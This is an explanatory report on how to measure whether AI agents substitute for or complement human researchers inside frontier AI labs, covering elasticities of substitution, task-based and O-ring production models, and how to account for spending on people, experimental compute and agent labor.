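# Measuring whether AI substitutes for or complements human researchers inside AI labs

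## What counts as a substitute and what as a complement

AI agents now do a large part of the research that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use to improve their AI models. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks of many steps, writing code and running programs, with little or no human help. Loosely speaking, economists call two inputs to production substitutes if a firm can use more of one in place of the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. Whether agents substitute for human researchers or complement them matters to the researchers and affects how fast AI can improve. Anyone who wants to answer this question from data must first decide which two inputs to compare and what would count as substitution. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, skips this step. It sets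 aside the difference between AI that augments researchers and AI that replaces them, reasonably, because the two mix in practice.

### What a frontier lab buys

A frontier lab trains AI models that are the best in existence or close to it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides such a lab's research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. In a simple experiment, the lab might train a small model with one change to the training recipe and compare it with a model trained without that change.

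In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better than Claude at picking worthwhile problems, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognizing when to abandon an approach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. By September, the company had what it calls an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged the results.

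A lab pays for its research mainly through four inputs:

- human researchers, a term that here takes in engineers as well as scientists;
- experimental compute, the computing power that goes into test runs and trials;
- training compute, the computing power that goes into the final training run of a released model;
- inference compute for research, the computing power that runs AI agents for the lab's own research, as opposed to serving customers.

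Inference compute for research is an unusual input because it gives the lab labor. AI labor is the research work that agents do inside the lab, and its quantity depends on how many chips the lab sets aside and how much work a model does per chip. In one Anthropic project on AI safety, agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. Individual researchers can run many agents at once, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

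Cognitive labor is the sum of the thinking and engineering work that human researchers and AI agents do on research.

### The elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of the inputs. Output here means research progress, which is hard to measure, but for now we treat it as a single number. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. A production function has constant returns to scale if doubling every input doubles the output.

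Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, as an example of strong complements, and butter and margarine, which are nearly interchangeable, as an example of substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, σ is 2 if a lab raises its ratio of AI labor to researchers by 2% when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to AI labor. The inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. At the extremes, a σ of zero means the lab needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like shoes, and an infinite σ means one can replace the other at a constant rate.

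In most production functions σ varies with the mix of inputs. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function keeps it the same everywhere, which is why nearly all the work on AI research uses it. For H human researchers and a quantity M of AI labor, output Y is

Y = [a·H^ρ + (1 − a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula as written breaks down, and its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = H^a · M^(1 − a).

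Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 100 units of AI labor and a weight of one half. Its output is then 100 for any value of σ. Now suppose AI labor grows to 400 while the number of researchers stays at 100.

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/400) = 160. Unlimited AI labor would bring it only to 200.
- With σ = 1, output is the square root of 100 × 400, which is 200. More AI labor keeps adding to it without limit, though ever more slowly.
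- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20)² = 225, again with no ceiling.

The three cases produce fairly similar output after a fourfold increase, but after a hundredfold increase their outputs are about 198, 1,000 and 3,025.

### Three pairs of inputs

Discussions of AI research attach the same symbol, σ, to at least three different pairs of inputs.

One pair is AI labor and human researchers, as in the example above. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this pair by assuming that AI can perform some research tasks and only people can perform the rest. The model counts only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, so Tadepalli states that it cannot show whether a shortage of experimental or training compute would hold research back. Outside the labs, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026)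 puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in software production at 0.25, which makes them strong complements there.

Another pair of inputs is total cognitive labor and experimental compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that an AI that perfectly substitutes for a human researcher already exists, and add the number of AI copies to the number of people. Their σ measures whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Perhaps it can, since good researchers pick their experiments carefully and learn a lot from small ones. But an idea in machine learning eventually needs a test, which requires compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from lab data in two ways and got opposite answers.

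Kwa's note concerns a third pair, coding and everything else one researcher does, such as thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If the researcher needs code and the other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding can at most double what that person produces, by freeing the time spent coding. If the two are closer to substitutes, so that more code can make up for less of the other work, the gain can be much larger.

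The elasticity for one of these pairs does not determine the others. If agents could do everything a researcher does for less money, the elasticity between AI labor and human labor would be infinite, and a lab that cared only about cost would stop paying people for research. But if cognitive labor and experimental compute had an elasticity of 0.5, with the same equal weights as before, quadrupling cognitive labor would multiply output by only 1.6, so the lab would still be short of chips after AI had replaced its researchers. Likewise, a finding that cognitive labor can substitute for compute would favor anyone selling cognitive labor, including humans, but it would not show that agents can substitute for people.

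The difference between pairs also separates two measures of what AI contributes. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's output, with experimental compute held fixed. The R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of the lab's overall progress, which also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress varies with labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Under that rule, with compute unchanged, doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

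### Three meanings of "substitute"

Even for a single pair of inputs, such as AI labor and human researchers, "substitute" has several exact meanings, three of which matter for an AI lab. In *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, Stern (2008) classifies ten elasticities from the economic literature and concludes that none is the one true elasticity of substitution, since different elasticities suit different purposes.

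The economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, σ, in 1932 to work out how the division of income between two inputs changes as their quantities change. When AI labor becomes cheaper and more plentiful relative to people, the human cost share (the fraction of total research spending that goes to people) falls if σ is above 1, stays the same if σ equals 1, and rises if σ is below 1.

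A person who asks whether AI makes researchers more valuable is probably asking whether having more agents raises or lowers researchers' marginal product, which is how much one more researcher adds to the lab's progress. Economists call two inputs q-substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal product of the other, and q-complements if it raises it.

Then there is employment. In everyday speech, machines have substituted for workers when fewer workers have jobs.

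These differ in the numerical example. The number of researchers stays at 100, AI labor rises from 100 to 400, and the lab pays for each input in proportion to its marginal product.

| | Before, for any σ | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 1 | After, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | 100 | 160 | 200 | 225 |
| Marginal product of a researcher | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Human share of spending | 50% | 80% | 50% | 33% |

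With σ = 2, the human share of spending drops from a half to a third, so by the spending test AI has substituted for people. But one more researcher now adds 0.75 to output, up from 0.50, so each researcher is worth 50% more. The human share falls only because total output has grown faster than the value of the researchers.

This is a general result. With two inputs and constant returns, more AI labor never lowers the marginal product of a researcher, however high σ is. Under constant returns, marginal products depend only on the ratio of the inputs, since a lab twice the size with the same mix gets the same benefit from one more person. Adding AI labor shifts that ratio in the same direction as sending some researchers home. And when researchers are scarcer relative to everything else, an extra one is worth more, or at worst the same. Fonseca, in *The Elasticity of Substitution*, derives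 the exact relation, which in the present notation is

σ = (F_H · F_M) / (F_HM · Y)

Here F_H and F_M are the marginal products of a researcher and of AI labor, and F_HM is the amount by which one more unit of AI labor raises the marginal product of a researcher. Solving gives F_HM = F_H · F_M / (σ · Y). Every term on the right-hand side is positive, so F_HM is positive. It shrinks as σ rises and reaches zero only when σ is infinite.

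Employment doesn't reliably follow either of the other two tests, because it also depends on wages and on how much research the lab wants. Suppose the lab with 100 researchers and 100 units of AI labor, at equal prices, sees the price of AI labor fall by three quarters while wages stay the same. With σ = 0.5, the lab needs only 75 researchers to produce its old output, even though the human share of spending rises to two thirds. If it keeps its old budget instead, it employs 133. With σ = 2, the old budget pays for only 40 researchers, but the lab will still employ more than 100 if its budget grows to more than two and a half times its old size. Hicks (1989), in *The Assumption of Constant Returns to Scale*, made a related point when he insisted on separating q-substitutes from p-substitutes. Two inputs are p-substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces the use of the other, and they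 can be q-complements at the same time.

Headcount alone is therefore poor evidence on σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. When budgets are also growing quickly, staff numbers could grow that fast whether σ is above or below 1.

The guarantee about marginal products holds for two inputs, but a real lab uses more than two. Suppose people and agents are perfect substitutes and share a fixed stock of experimental compute, with exponents of 0.55 for cognitive labor and 0.45 for compute. If AI labor rises from 100 to 400 alongside 100 researchers, cognitive labor rises from 200 to 500, and the marginal product of a researcher falls by about a third because more labor shares the same compute. If compute also grew two and a half times, the marginal product would not fall. Even without perfect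 substitution, extra AI labor lowers the marginal product of a researcher with these exponents whenever the elasticity of substitution between people and agents (σ) is above roughly 2.2, which is 1 divided by 0.45. Diminishing returns can have the same effect, for instance where researchers and agents working in parallel duplicate each other's discoveries. So AI can make researchers less valuable at the margin, but a σ above 1 is not enough to show that it does.

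### Why forecasters care

If σ between people and AI labor is below 1, human labor continues to limit AI progress. In the example with σ = 0.5, 100 researchers cannot exceed an output of 200, however many agents they have. Anthropic describes how such a limit could arise in practice, with agents writing code faster than people can review it. The ceiling can rise as AI learns to do more of the work, and Tadepalli finds that acceleration can feed on itself even with σ below 1, if AI takes over the human-only tasks fast enough and becomes cheap enough to run. If σ is above 1, a fixed number of people sets no ceiling, and compute becomes the likelier constraint. The labs have tied decisions to AI's effect on research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as its earlier sustained pace, where the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than extra compute.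 In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company has already crossed that threshold.

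## Modeling research as a set of tasks

The CES function gives AI labor and human researchers fixed weights, so it can't represent how agents inside the labs keep taking over kinds of work that only people could do a year earlier. Economists usually handle this sort of change with a task model, which splits production into many small tasks, assigns each one to people or machines, and combines the results. A central number in such a model is the automated task share, α, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do on its own. As α rises, a researcher can become more valuable and later less valuable, even if σ stays the same.

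### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of this work builds on the economic framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). When machines take over tasks, people lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology also creates new tasks at which people are better than machines (the reinstatement effect). In a lab, an agent that writes training code displaces the engineer who used to write it. Researchers then have more experiments to interpret, and somebody has to review the agent's code.

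In this framework, automation always lowers labor's share of income. It can also lower the demand for labor, even as productivity rises, if displacement outweighs the productivity effect. New tasks always raise both labor's share and the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo used US industry data to separate these effects. They attributed three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

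Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put more weight on how tasks complement one another. They start from the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. As some activities become very productive, a growing share of spending goes to essential activities that have improved little, and these end up limiting growth. According to a comparison of the two frameworks published by BBVA OpenMind, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model needs a continuous supply of new tasks to keep labor's share of income steady, while in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model complementarity can keep it steady. Someone studying an AI lab would therefore look for new kinds of human work under Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and for old kinds that agents still can't do under Aghion, Jones and Jones's.

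### From tasks to a production function

Tadepalli applies the model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research, replacing capital with inference compute. A lab has L researchers and a quantity X of effective AI labor, measured in researcher-equivalents. L and X correspond to H and M in the earlier CES formula. X grows when the lab runs agents on more chips or gets more work out of each chip. α grows when models become able to do new tasks. Tadepalli calls work per chip "efficiency" and α "capability."

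Within a task that AI can do, the model treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, so one researcher-equivalent of AI labor does exactly what one more person would do. Between tasks, the elasticity σ is below 1, so a lab that neglects its analysis cannot fully make up for it by running more experiments. Let r be the labor that goes into a task from either source, scaled so that a lab spreading 100 people evenly over all its tasks has r = 100 in each. Research capacity is then

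R = [average of r^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before.

Suppose for now that every researcher works on tasks that AI cannot do. All tasks matter equally and complement one another, so the lab gets the most from its agents by spreading them evenly over the automated tasks, and the most from its researchers by spreading them evenly over the rest. The agents cover only a fraction α of the tasks, so each automated task gets X/α. Each human-only task gets L/(1 − α). Averaging over the two groups gives

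R = [α·(X/α)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and, because 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, this simplifies to

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is a CES function of L and X. Its elasticity of substitution equals the elasticity between tasks, even though AI and people are perfect substitutes within every automated task, because once AI and people have specialized, more AI labor only adds to tasks that already have plenty of it. The weights, which were arbitrary in the earlier formula, now depend on α.

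The derivation supposed that researchers stay on the human-only tasks. That is best for the lab as long as an automated task gets more labor than a human-only one, meaning that X/α is greater than L/(1 − α). The two are equal when α reaches the threshold

α* = X/(L + X).

Above the threshold, agents are spread so thinly across the automated tasks that some researchers contribute more by returning to those tasks. They return until every task gets the same amount of labor, which makes research capacity L + X. A researcher and a unit of AI labor are then interchangeable, so the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite.

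With 100 researchers and 300 units of AI labor, α* is 0.75. If α were 0.9, the human-only tasks would occupy 40 researchers, and the other 60 would work alongside agents on tasks that agents can do. So people may keep doing a task long after AI can do it, because the lab has too little AI labor to cover all such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give other reasons to distinguish "automatability" from automation, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing research that AI can do at the same cost.

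If α stays below 1 and AI labor is unlimited, research capacity approaches L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). With 100 researchers and σ = 0.5, this ceiling is 400 when AI can do half the tasks and 1,600 when it can do three quarters.

The model's results depend heavily on σ, and Tadepalli has no direct estimate of it for research tasks. The paper uses 0.61, the value in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI. It notes that comparable models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how capital substitutes for labor across the whole economy, and designing an experiment and analyzing one may not substitute for each other to the same degree.

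### The rise and fall of a researcher's value

In this example, the lab has 100 researchers and 300 units of AI labor, its research consists of 100 equally important tasks, and σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes R = 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L). The table shows what happens as AI learns to do more of the tasks while the amounts of AI and human labor stay the same. The human share is the number of researchers times their marginal product, divided by research capacity.

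| Automated task share α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor on each automated task | none | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Researchers on each human-only task | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Research capacity | 100 | 171 | 300 | 357 | 400 |
| Marginal product of a researcher | 1 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| Human share of output value | 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The human share falls throughout, while the value of one more researcher more than doubles and then drops back to where it started. The marginal product works out as

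[R·(1 − α)/L]^(1/σ)

which is research capacity divided by the labor on each human-only task, raised to the power 1/σ. When α goes from 0.25 to 0.5, research capacity grows by 75% and the number of researchers on each human-only task by only 50%, so an extra researcher is worth more. When α goes from 0.5 to 0.75, capacity grows by a third while the number on each remaining task doubles. Researchers have crowded onto too few tasks to be scarce there any longer.

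*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models the wider economy, with the same two forces acting on wages. More productive machines push wages up, while having fewer tasks left for humans pushes them down. When tasks are complements, the two forces cancel exactly in the long run and wages stop growing.

The turning point depends on how much AI labor the lab has. With σ = 0.5, the marginal product peaks when the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, equals the square root of L/(L + X), which is one half in the example. A lab with 9,900 units of AI labor and 100 researchers would reach the peak only when AI could do 90% of the tasks, and an extra researcher would then add about 30 times as much as before AI. The exact elasticity matters less. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the marginal product in the original lab at α = 0.5 is 2.11 instead of 2.25, and it still falls back to 1 at the threshold.

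The earlier result that more AI labor never lowers a researcher's marginal product still holds for a given production function, but a rise in α changes the function. If α stays at 0.5 and AI labor triples to 900, a researcher's marginal product rises from 2.25 to 3.24 and the human share rises from 0.75 to 0.90, as expected when σ is below 1. If α also rises to 0.75, the marginal product rises further, to 4, but the human share falls to 0.50.

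So two labs with the same σ and the same growth in AI labor could see their human shares move in opposite directions. A falling human share of spending would point to a σ above 1 if the weights were fixed, but it may only mean that agents have learned to do more tasks, and spending data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

The return to exactly 1 at the threshold also depends on leaving experimental compute out of the model. Suppose that progress grows with research capacity to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rough rule, and that the lab's experimental compute stays fixed. Then one more researcher adds 1.37 times as much to progress as before AI when α = 0.5, but only 0.54 times as much when α = 0.75.

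### When the quality of each task multiplies the rest

In Tadepalli's model, a lab can make up for mediocre work on a task by doing more of it. This doesn't hold for a lot of research, because a well-run experiment is worth little if the idea behind it is bad or somebody misreads the results.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build a model around this kind of dependence. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, by way of a 1993 theory of production by the economist Michael Kremer. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A job has n tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. A worker divides h hours among the tasks and achieves a quality of a times the hours spent on each, where a is the worker's ability. The firm can hand over any task to a machine that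 does it at a fixed quality θ. If machines take k tasks and the worker divides the hours evenly among the others, output is

θ^k · [a·h/(n − k)]^(n − k).

Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week equally among four tasks: choosing an idea, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the results. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1, so output is 1. If an agent runs the experiments, also at a quality of 1, the researcher has 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. If an agent takes over the analysis as well, at the same quality, output rises to 4. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain from spending more time on fewer tasks the focus mechanism.

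Because of it, AI can be worth using for tasks that it does worse than the person. In the example, handing over the first task raises output as long as θ is above 0.42. For the second task, θ has to exceed 0.59, and for the third it has to exceed 1. The last task is much harder to take over. The researcher by then spends all 40 hours on it and does it at a quality of 4, so an agent has to be better than that before output rises. (These figures ignore what the AI costs.)

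A lab also cares about salaries. Imas argues that this makes the last task the most tempting to automate, because a firm can do without the worker only once every task is automated. A researcher could therefore become steadily more valuable and then, fairly quickly, unnecessary. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that adoption can come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so it may do best to automate several at once.

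The two models agree that automating part of a job can raise the value of the person who does the rest. Both therefore conflict with the common practice of scoring occupations by the share of tasks that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb point out that this practice overstates displacement when tasks complement one another. In Tadepalli's model, researchers start to lose value well before AI can do everything, because they crowd onto the remaining tasks, whereas in the O-ring model a researcher's value can hold up until AI can do the last task.

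The two models also differ in how poor AI work affects research. In Tadepalli's model, a more error-prone agent is just a less efficient one, and more chips can compensate. In the O-ring model, agents that do a task half as well halve the value of the whole project. If labs find that researchers regularly discard or redo agents' work, no matter how much the agents produce, the O-ring model is probably closer to the truth. The O-ring model also implies that counting experiments would miss much of what AI contributes, since part of the gain comes from people having more time to develop better ideas and do closer analysis.

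In the O-ring model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, which is higher than the model's name might suggest. This is because a product of qualities has the same form as a Cobb–Douglas function. Output therefore has no ceiling of the kind found in Tadepalli's model. The tasks depend so strongly on one another because doubling the quality of all four multiplies output by 16, an effect that an estimate of σ would not capture.

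### Weak points

Both models use a fixed list of tasks, so they leave out Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks for humans. AI labs already have such tasks, including supervising agents. Suppose supervision adds enough human-only work to lower α from 0.6 to 0.5 in the numerical example. The human share of output value then goes back up from 0.57 to 0.75, even though AI can still do everything it could before. Measuring α on last year's task list would miss this change, because the result would still be 0.6.

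The tasks that make up a job can change too. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital can have its radiologists also oversee the AI, or it can split the remaining work between a clinician and a specialist in oversight, and the two choices reward different skills. A study that keeps the old job descriptions will get the effect on workers wrong, and *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that the error can go in either direction. Comparing "research engineers" before and after a lab adopts agents has the same problem if the lab has quietly changed what research engineers do.

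The models also assume that AI takes over tasks one at a time and does them much as people did. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may do best to give AI a whole run of adjacent steps, including some that people do better, because handing work back and forth takes extra work. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the adjacent ones. A lab might let an agent design, run and analyze an experiment, even if people are better at the design. A list that rates each task separately would then understate how much AI does.

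*Workflows and Automation* models the opposite possibility, in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because people still do some of them to keep up their skills. The larger gains come when the rest of the cluster is automated. Researchers who stop running their own experiments may well get worse at choosing them, in which case the time saved is a poor measure of the benefit.

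Perfect substitution between people and AI within a task is a convenient assumption, not an empirical finding. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cost of AI rises steeply as the required accuracy approaches perfection. Firms therefore often save money by having AI do most of a task and people finish it, even where full automation is possible. These estimates are for computer vision, and coding agents may have different costs. Still, whether AI can do a task is seldom a yes-or-no question. *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (Gans, 2025) sets out a version of the task model with a separate elasticity of substitution between people and machines within each task. If that elasticity is finite and people contribute something to every task, researchers and agents never become fully interchangeable, and Tadepalli's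 threshold becomes a gradual transition.

Perhaps the model's most serious omission is the differences between researchers. Tadepalli criticizes simpler models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Separating tasks avoids the same implication about AI replacing humans in research overall, but L is still a headcount, and within each task more labor can still make up for lower quality. An AI with better judgment about research directions than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task, a limit Tadepalli acknowledges.

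Differences between researchers matter because the gains from automation come partly from moving people to other tasks. *GATE* includes a case in which each worker has skills for only one task and cannot move. In the example at α = 0.5, that assumption reduces research capacity from 300 to 175. An additional researcher with skills for the human-only tasks then adds 3.06 to capacity, while one whose task AI has taken over adds 0.06, an about fiftyfold difference that an average over the whole staff would hide. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) lets workers differ in their skill at each task and finds that inequality often falls at first as the technology improves and then rises.

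### What each case predicts for a lab's records

People who argue about AI in research often have one of three situations in mind. AI is a tool if people still do every task but do some faster. It is a partial replacement if agents do some tasks on their own and people do the rest, and a full replacement if agents can do every task. In Tadepalli's model, several signs of full replacement appear before agents can do every task, once α passes α*, because an extra researcher is then worth no more than an extra unit of AI labor.

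AI can have similar effects on output whether it speeds up researchers' work or replaces them on some tasks. If AI makes the 100 researchers four times as fast at half of their tasks, with σ = 0.5, research capacity rises to 178, about the same as when agents take over a quarter of the tasks. But the researchers still spend a third of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up, whereas they would spend none if agents did those tasks alone.

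Pay and headcount are hard to interpret even when the technology is well understood. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Wages of accounting clerks rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and wages of inventory clerks fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. The paper attributes the difference to whether automation took over the less expert or the more expert part of the job. In a lab, automating routine coding could raise the pay of a smaller group with good research judgment, while automating that judgment could lead to a larger group with lower pay.

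Payroll records can also miss changes in the work. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* points out that people put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy, so jobs with identical pay and paid hours can involve different work. A researcher who likes writing code may keep writing it by hand. Time use and logs come closest to showing who does which task, though they don't show whether the human part was necessary. The table's entries for spending and pay assume that the lab pays for each input according to its marginal product.

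| | Tool | Partial replacement | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares | Human share stays high, and AI spending grows roughly with the number of researchers | Human share falls as α rises, but recovers if AI labor grows while α stays the same | Human share falls toward zero as AI labor grows |
| Pay | Rises with output per researcher | Rises at first and may fall later, with large gaps between people whose tasks remain and people whose tasks do not | No higher than the cost of agents that do the same work |
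| Headcount | Up or down, depending on the research budget | Up or down, with hiring shifting toward the human-only tasks | Falls once agents are cheaper, unless regulation or slow adoption keeps people on |
| Time use | People work on every task, but spend less time on those that AI speeds up | People spend almost no time on automated tasks and more on the others | People who remain work on tasks that agents also do |
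| Content of logs | Short sessions that a person starts, steers and edits | Long unattended runs for some kinds of task and hardly any for others | Unattended runs for every kind of task, including the choice of research direction, with no benefit from human corrections |

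## Accounting for people, experiments and AI labor

A falling human share of research spending is one possible sign that agents are replacing researchers, but that share depends heavily on how the lab classifies its costs. Cunningham and colleagues count the split of R&D spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference for research among the biggest unknowns about AI research. Public figures mostly cover a company's total compute and staff, and converting them into shares of a research budget requires several choices, each of which can change the result substantially.

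### What to count

The accounts need both a dollar figure and a quantity for each input, because a lab can spend more on an input without getting more of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put that year's rise in the hourly price of AI chips at about 30%, so a lab that spent 30% more on experiments at those prices got no extra chip time.

| Input | Dollars | Quantity |
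|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Pay, including stock | Hours or years of work |
| Experimental compute | Cost of the chips that run tests | Chip-hours or arithmetic operations |
| Inference compute for research | Cost of the chips that run agents | Chip-hours, plus a measure of the AI labor they supply |

Training compute has a separate entry and is not counted in the shares below, because a final training run mostly applies research the lab has already done. Purchased data also needs its own entry. To add up chips of different types, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

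A lab has to classify computing by its purpose, because the same type of calculation can count as either AI labor or part of an experiment. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. But a small reinforcement learning run that tests a new method is an experiment, so all its chip-hours count as experimental compute. If an agent launches that run, the agent's own inference counts as AI labor, while the run still counts as an experiment.

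The share of compute that goes to final training runs can also depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If final runs take 10% of a lab's chip-hours and reach 30% of the chips' peak speed, while everything else reaches 15%, final runs account for 18% of the operations. Chip-hours track spending better because the lab also pays for idle chips.

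### How the choices change the shares

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, each earning $500,000 a year in cash and $1.5 million in stock. It uses a billion chip-hours for experiments, at $2 an hour. Its agents do work that would cost customers $1 billion at list prices but costs the lab $500 million to run. The table shows how the budget divides under different methods of counting. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

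| Method | Human pay | Experimental compute | AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay, agents at internal cost | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Full pay, agents at list price | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Cash pay only, agents at internal cost | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Cash pay only, agents at list price | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Full pay of all 2,000 staff, agents at internal cost | 62% | 31% | 8% |

The lab is the same in every row, but people's share of its spending on cognitive labor falls from 80% under the first method to a third under the fourth.

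Leaving out stock is probably the worst of these errors. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across some 4,000 staff, or about $6 billion in total, according to company data reported by TechSpot. The right figure is the value of the stock when the lab grants it, spread over the years the employee has to work for it. Later gains in the share price don't count, because the lab never decided to pay that extra amount for research.

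Whether to count only researchers or all staff matters less than counting consistently. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. That is sensible because they also contribute to research and use agents. The mistake in the last row is comparing the whole company's pay with only the research department's computing.

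The right price for agent labor depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. If the lab would otherwise use them to serve paying customers, an hour of agent time costs the revenue it gives up, which may be close to the list price. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the cost is little more than electricity. OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at list prices, which is easy to reproduce but probably overstates the cost. The example sets the internal cost at half the list price, following Epoch AI, which considered a 50% margin on inference plausible for OpenAI in 2024.

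Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, so their invoices show the cost. Google and Meta mostly own theirs, and their books show depreciation instead. Market rent is a better measure of cost, because a chip that the company has fully written off looks free in the books even if it could still earn rent. Google and Meta also divide their chips between AI research and other businesses, so the number they own is a poor guide to how much compute their labs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute that each lab uses, whoever owns it.

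### Public figures on compute and staff

The best-known breakdown for a frontier lab is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. If the company spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

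Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model to find out how much of this went to final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3 per chip. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, leaving roughly $4.5 billion for everything else. That remainder is at best an upper limit on experimental compute, because it also includes generating synthetic training data, training models that OpenAI never released, and any inference for research.

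Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate what a final run cost, they used

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

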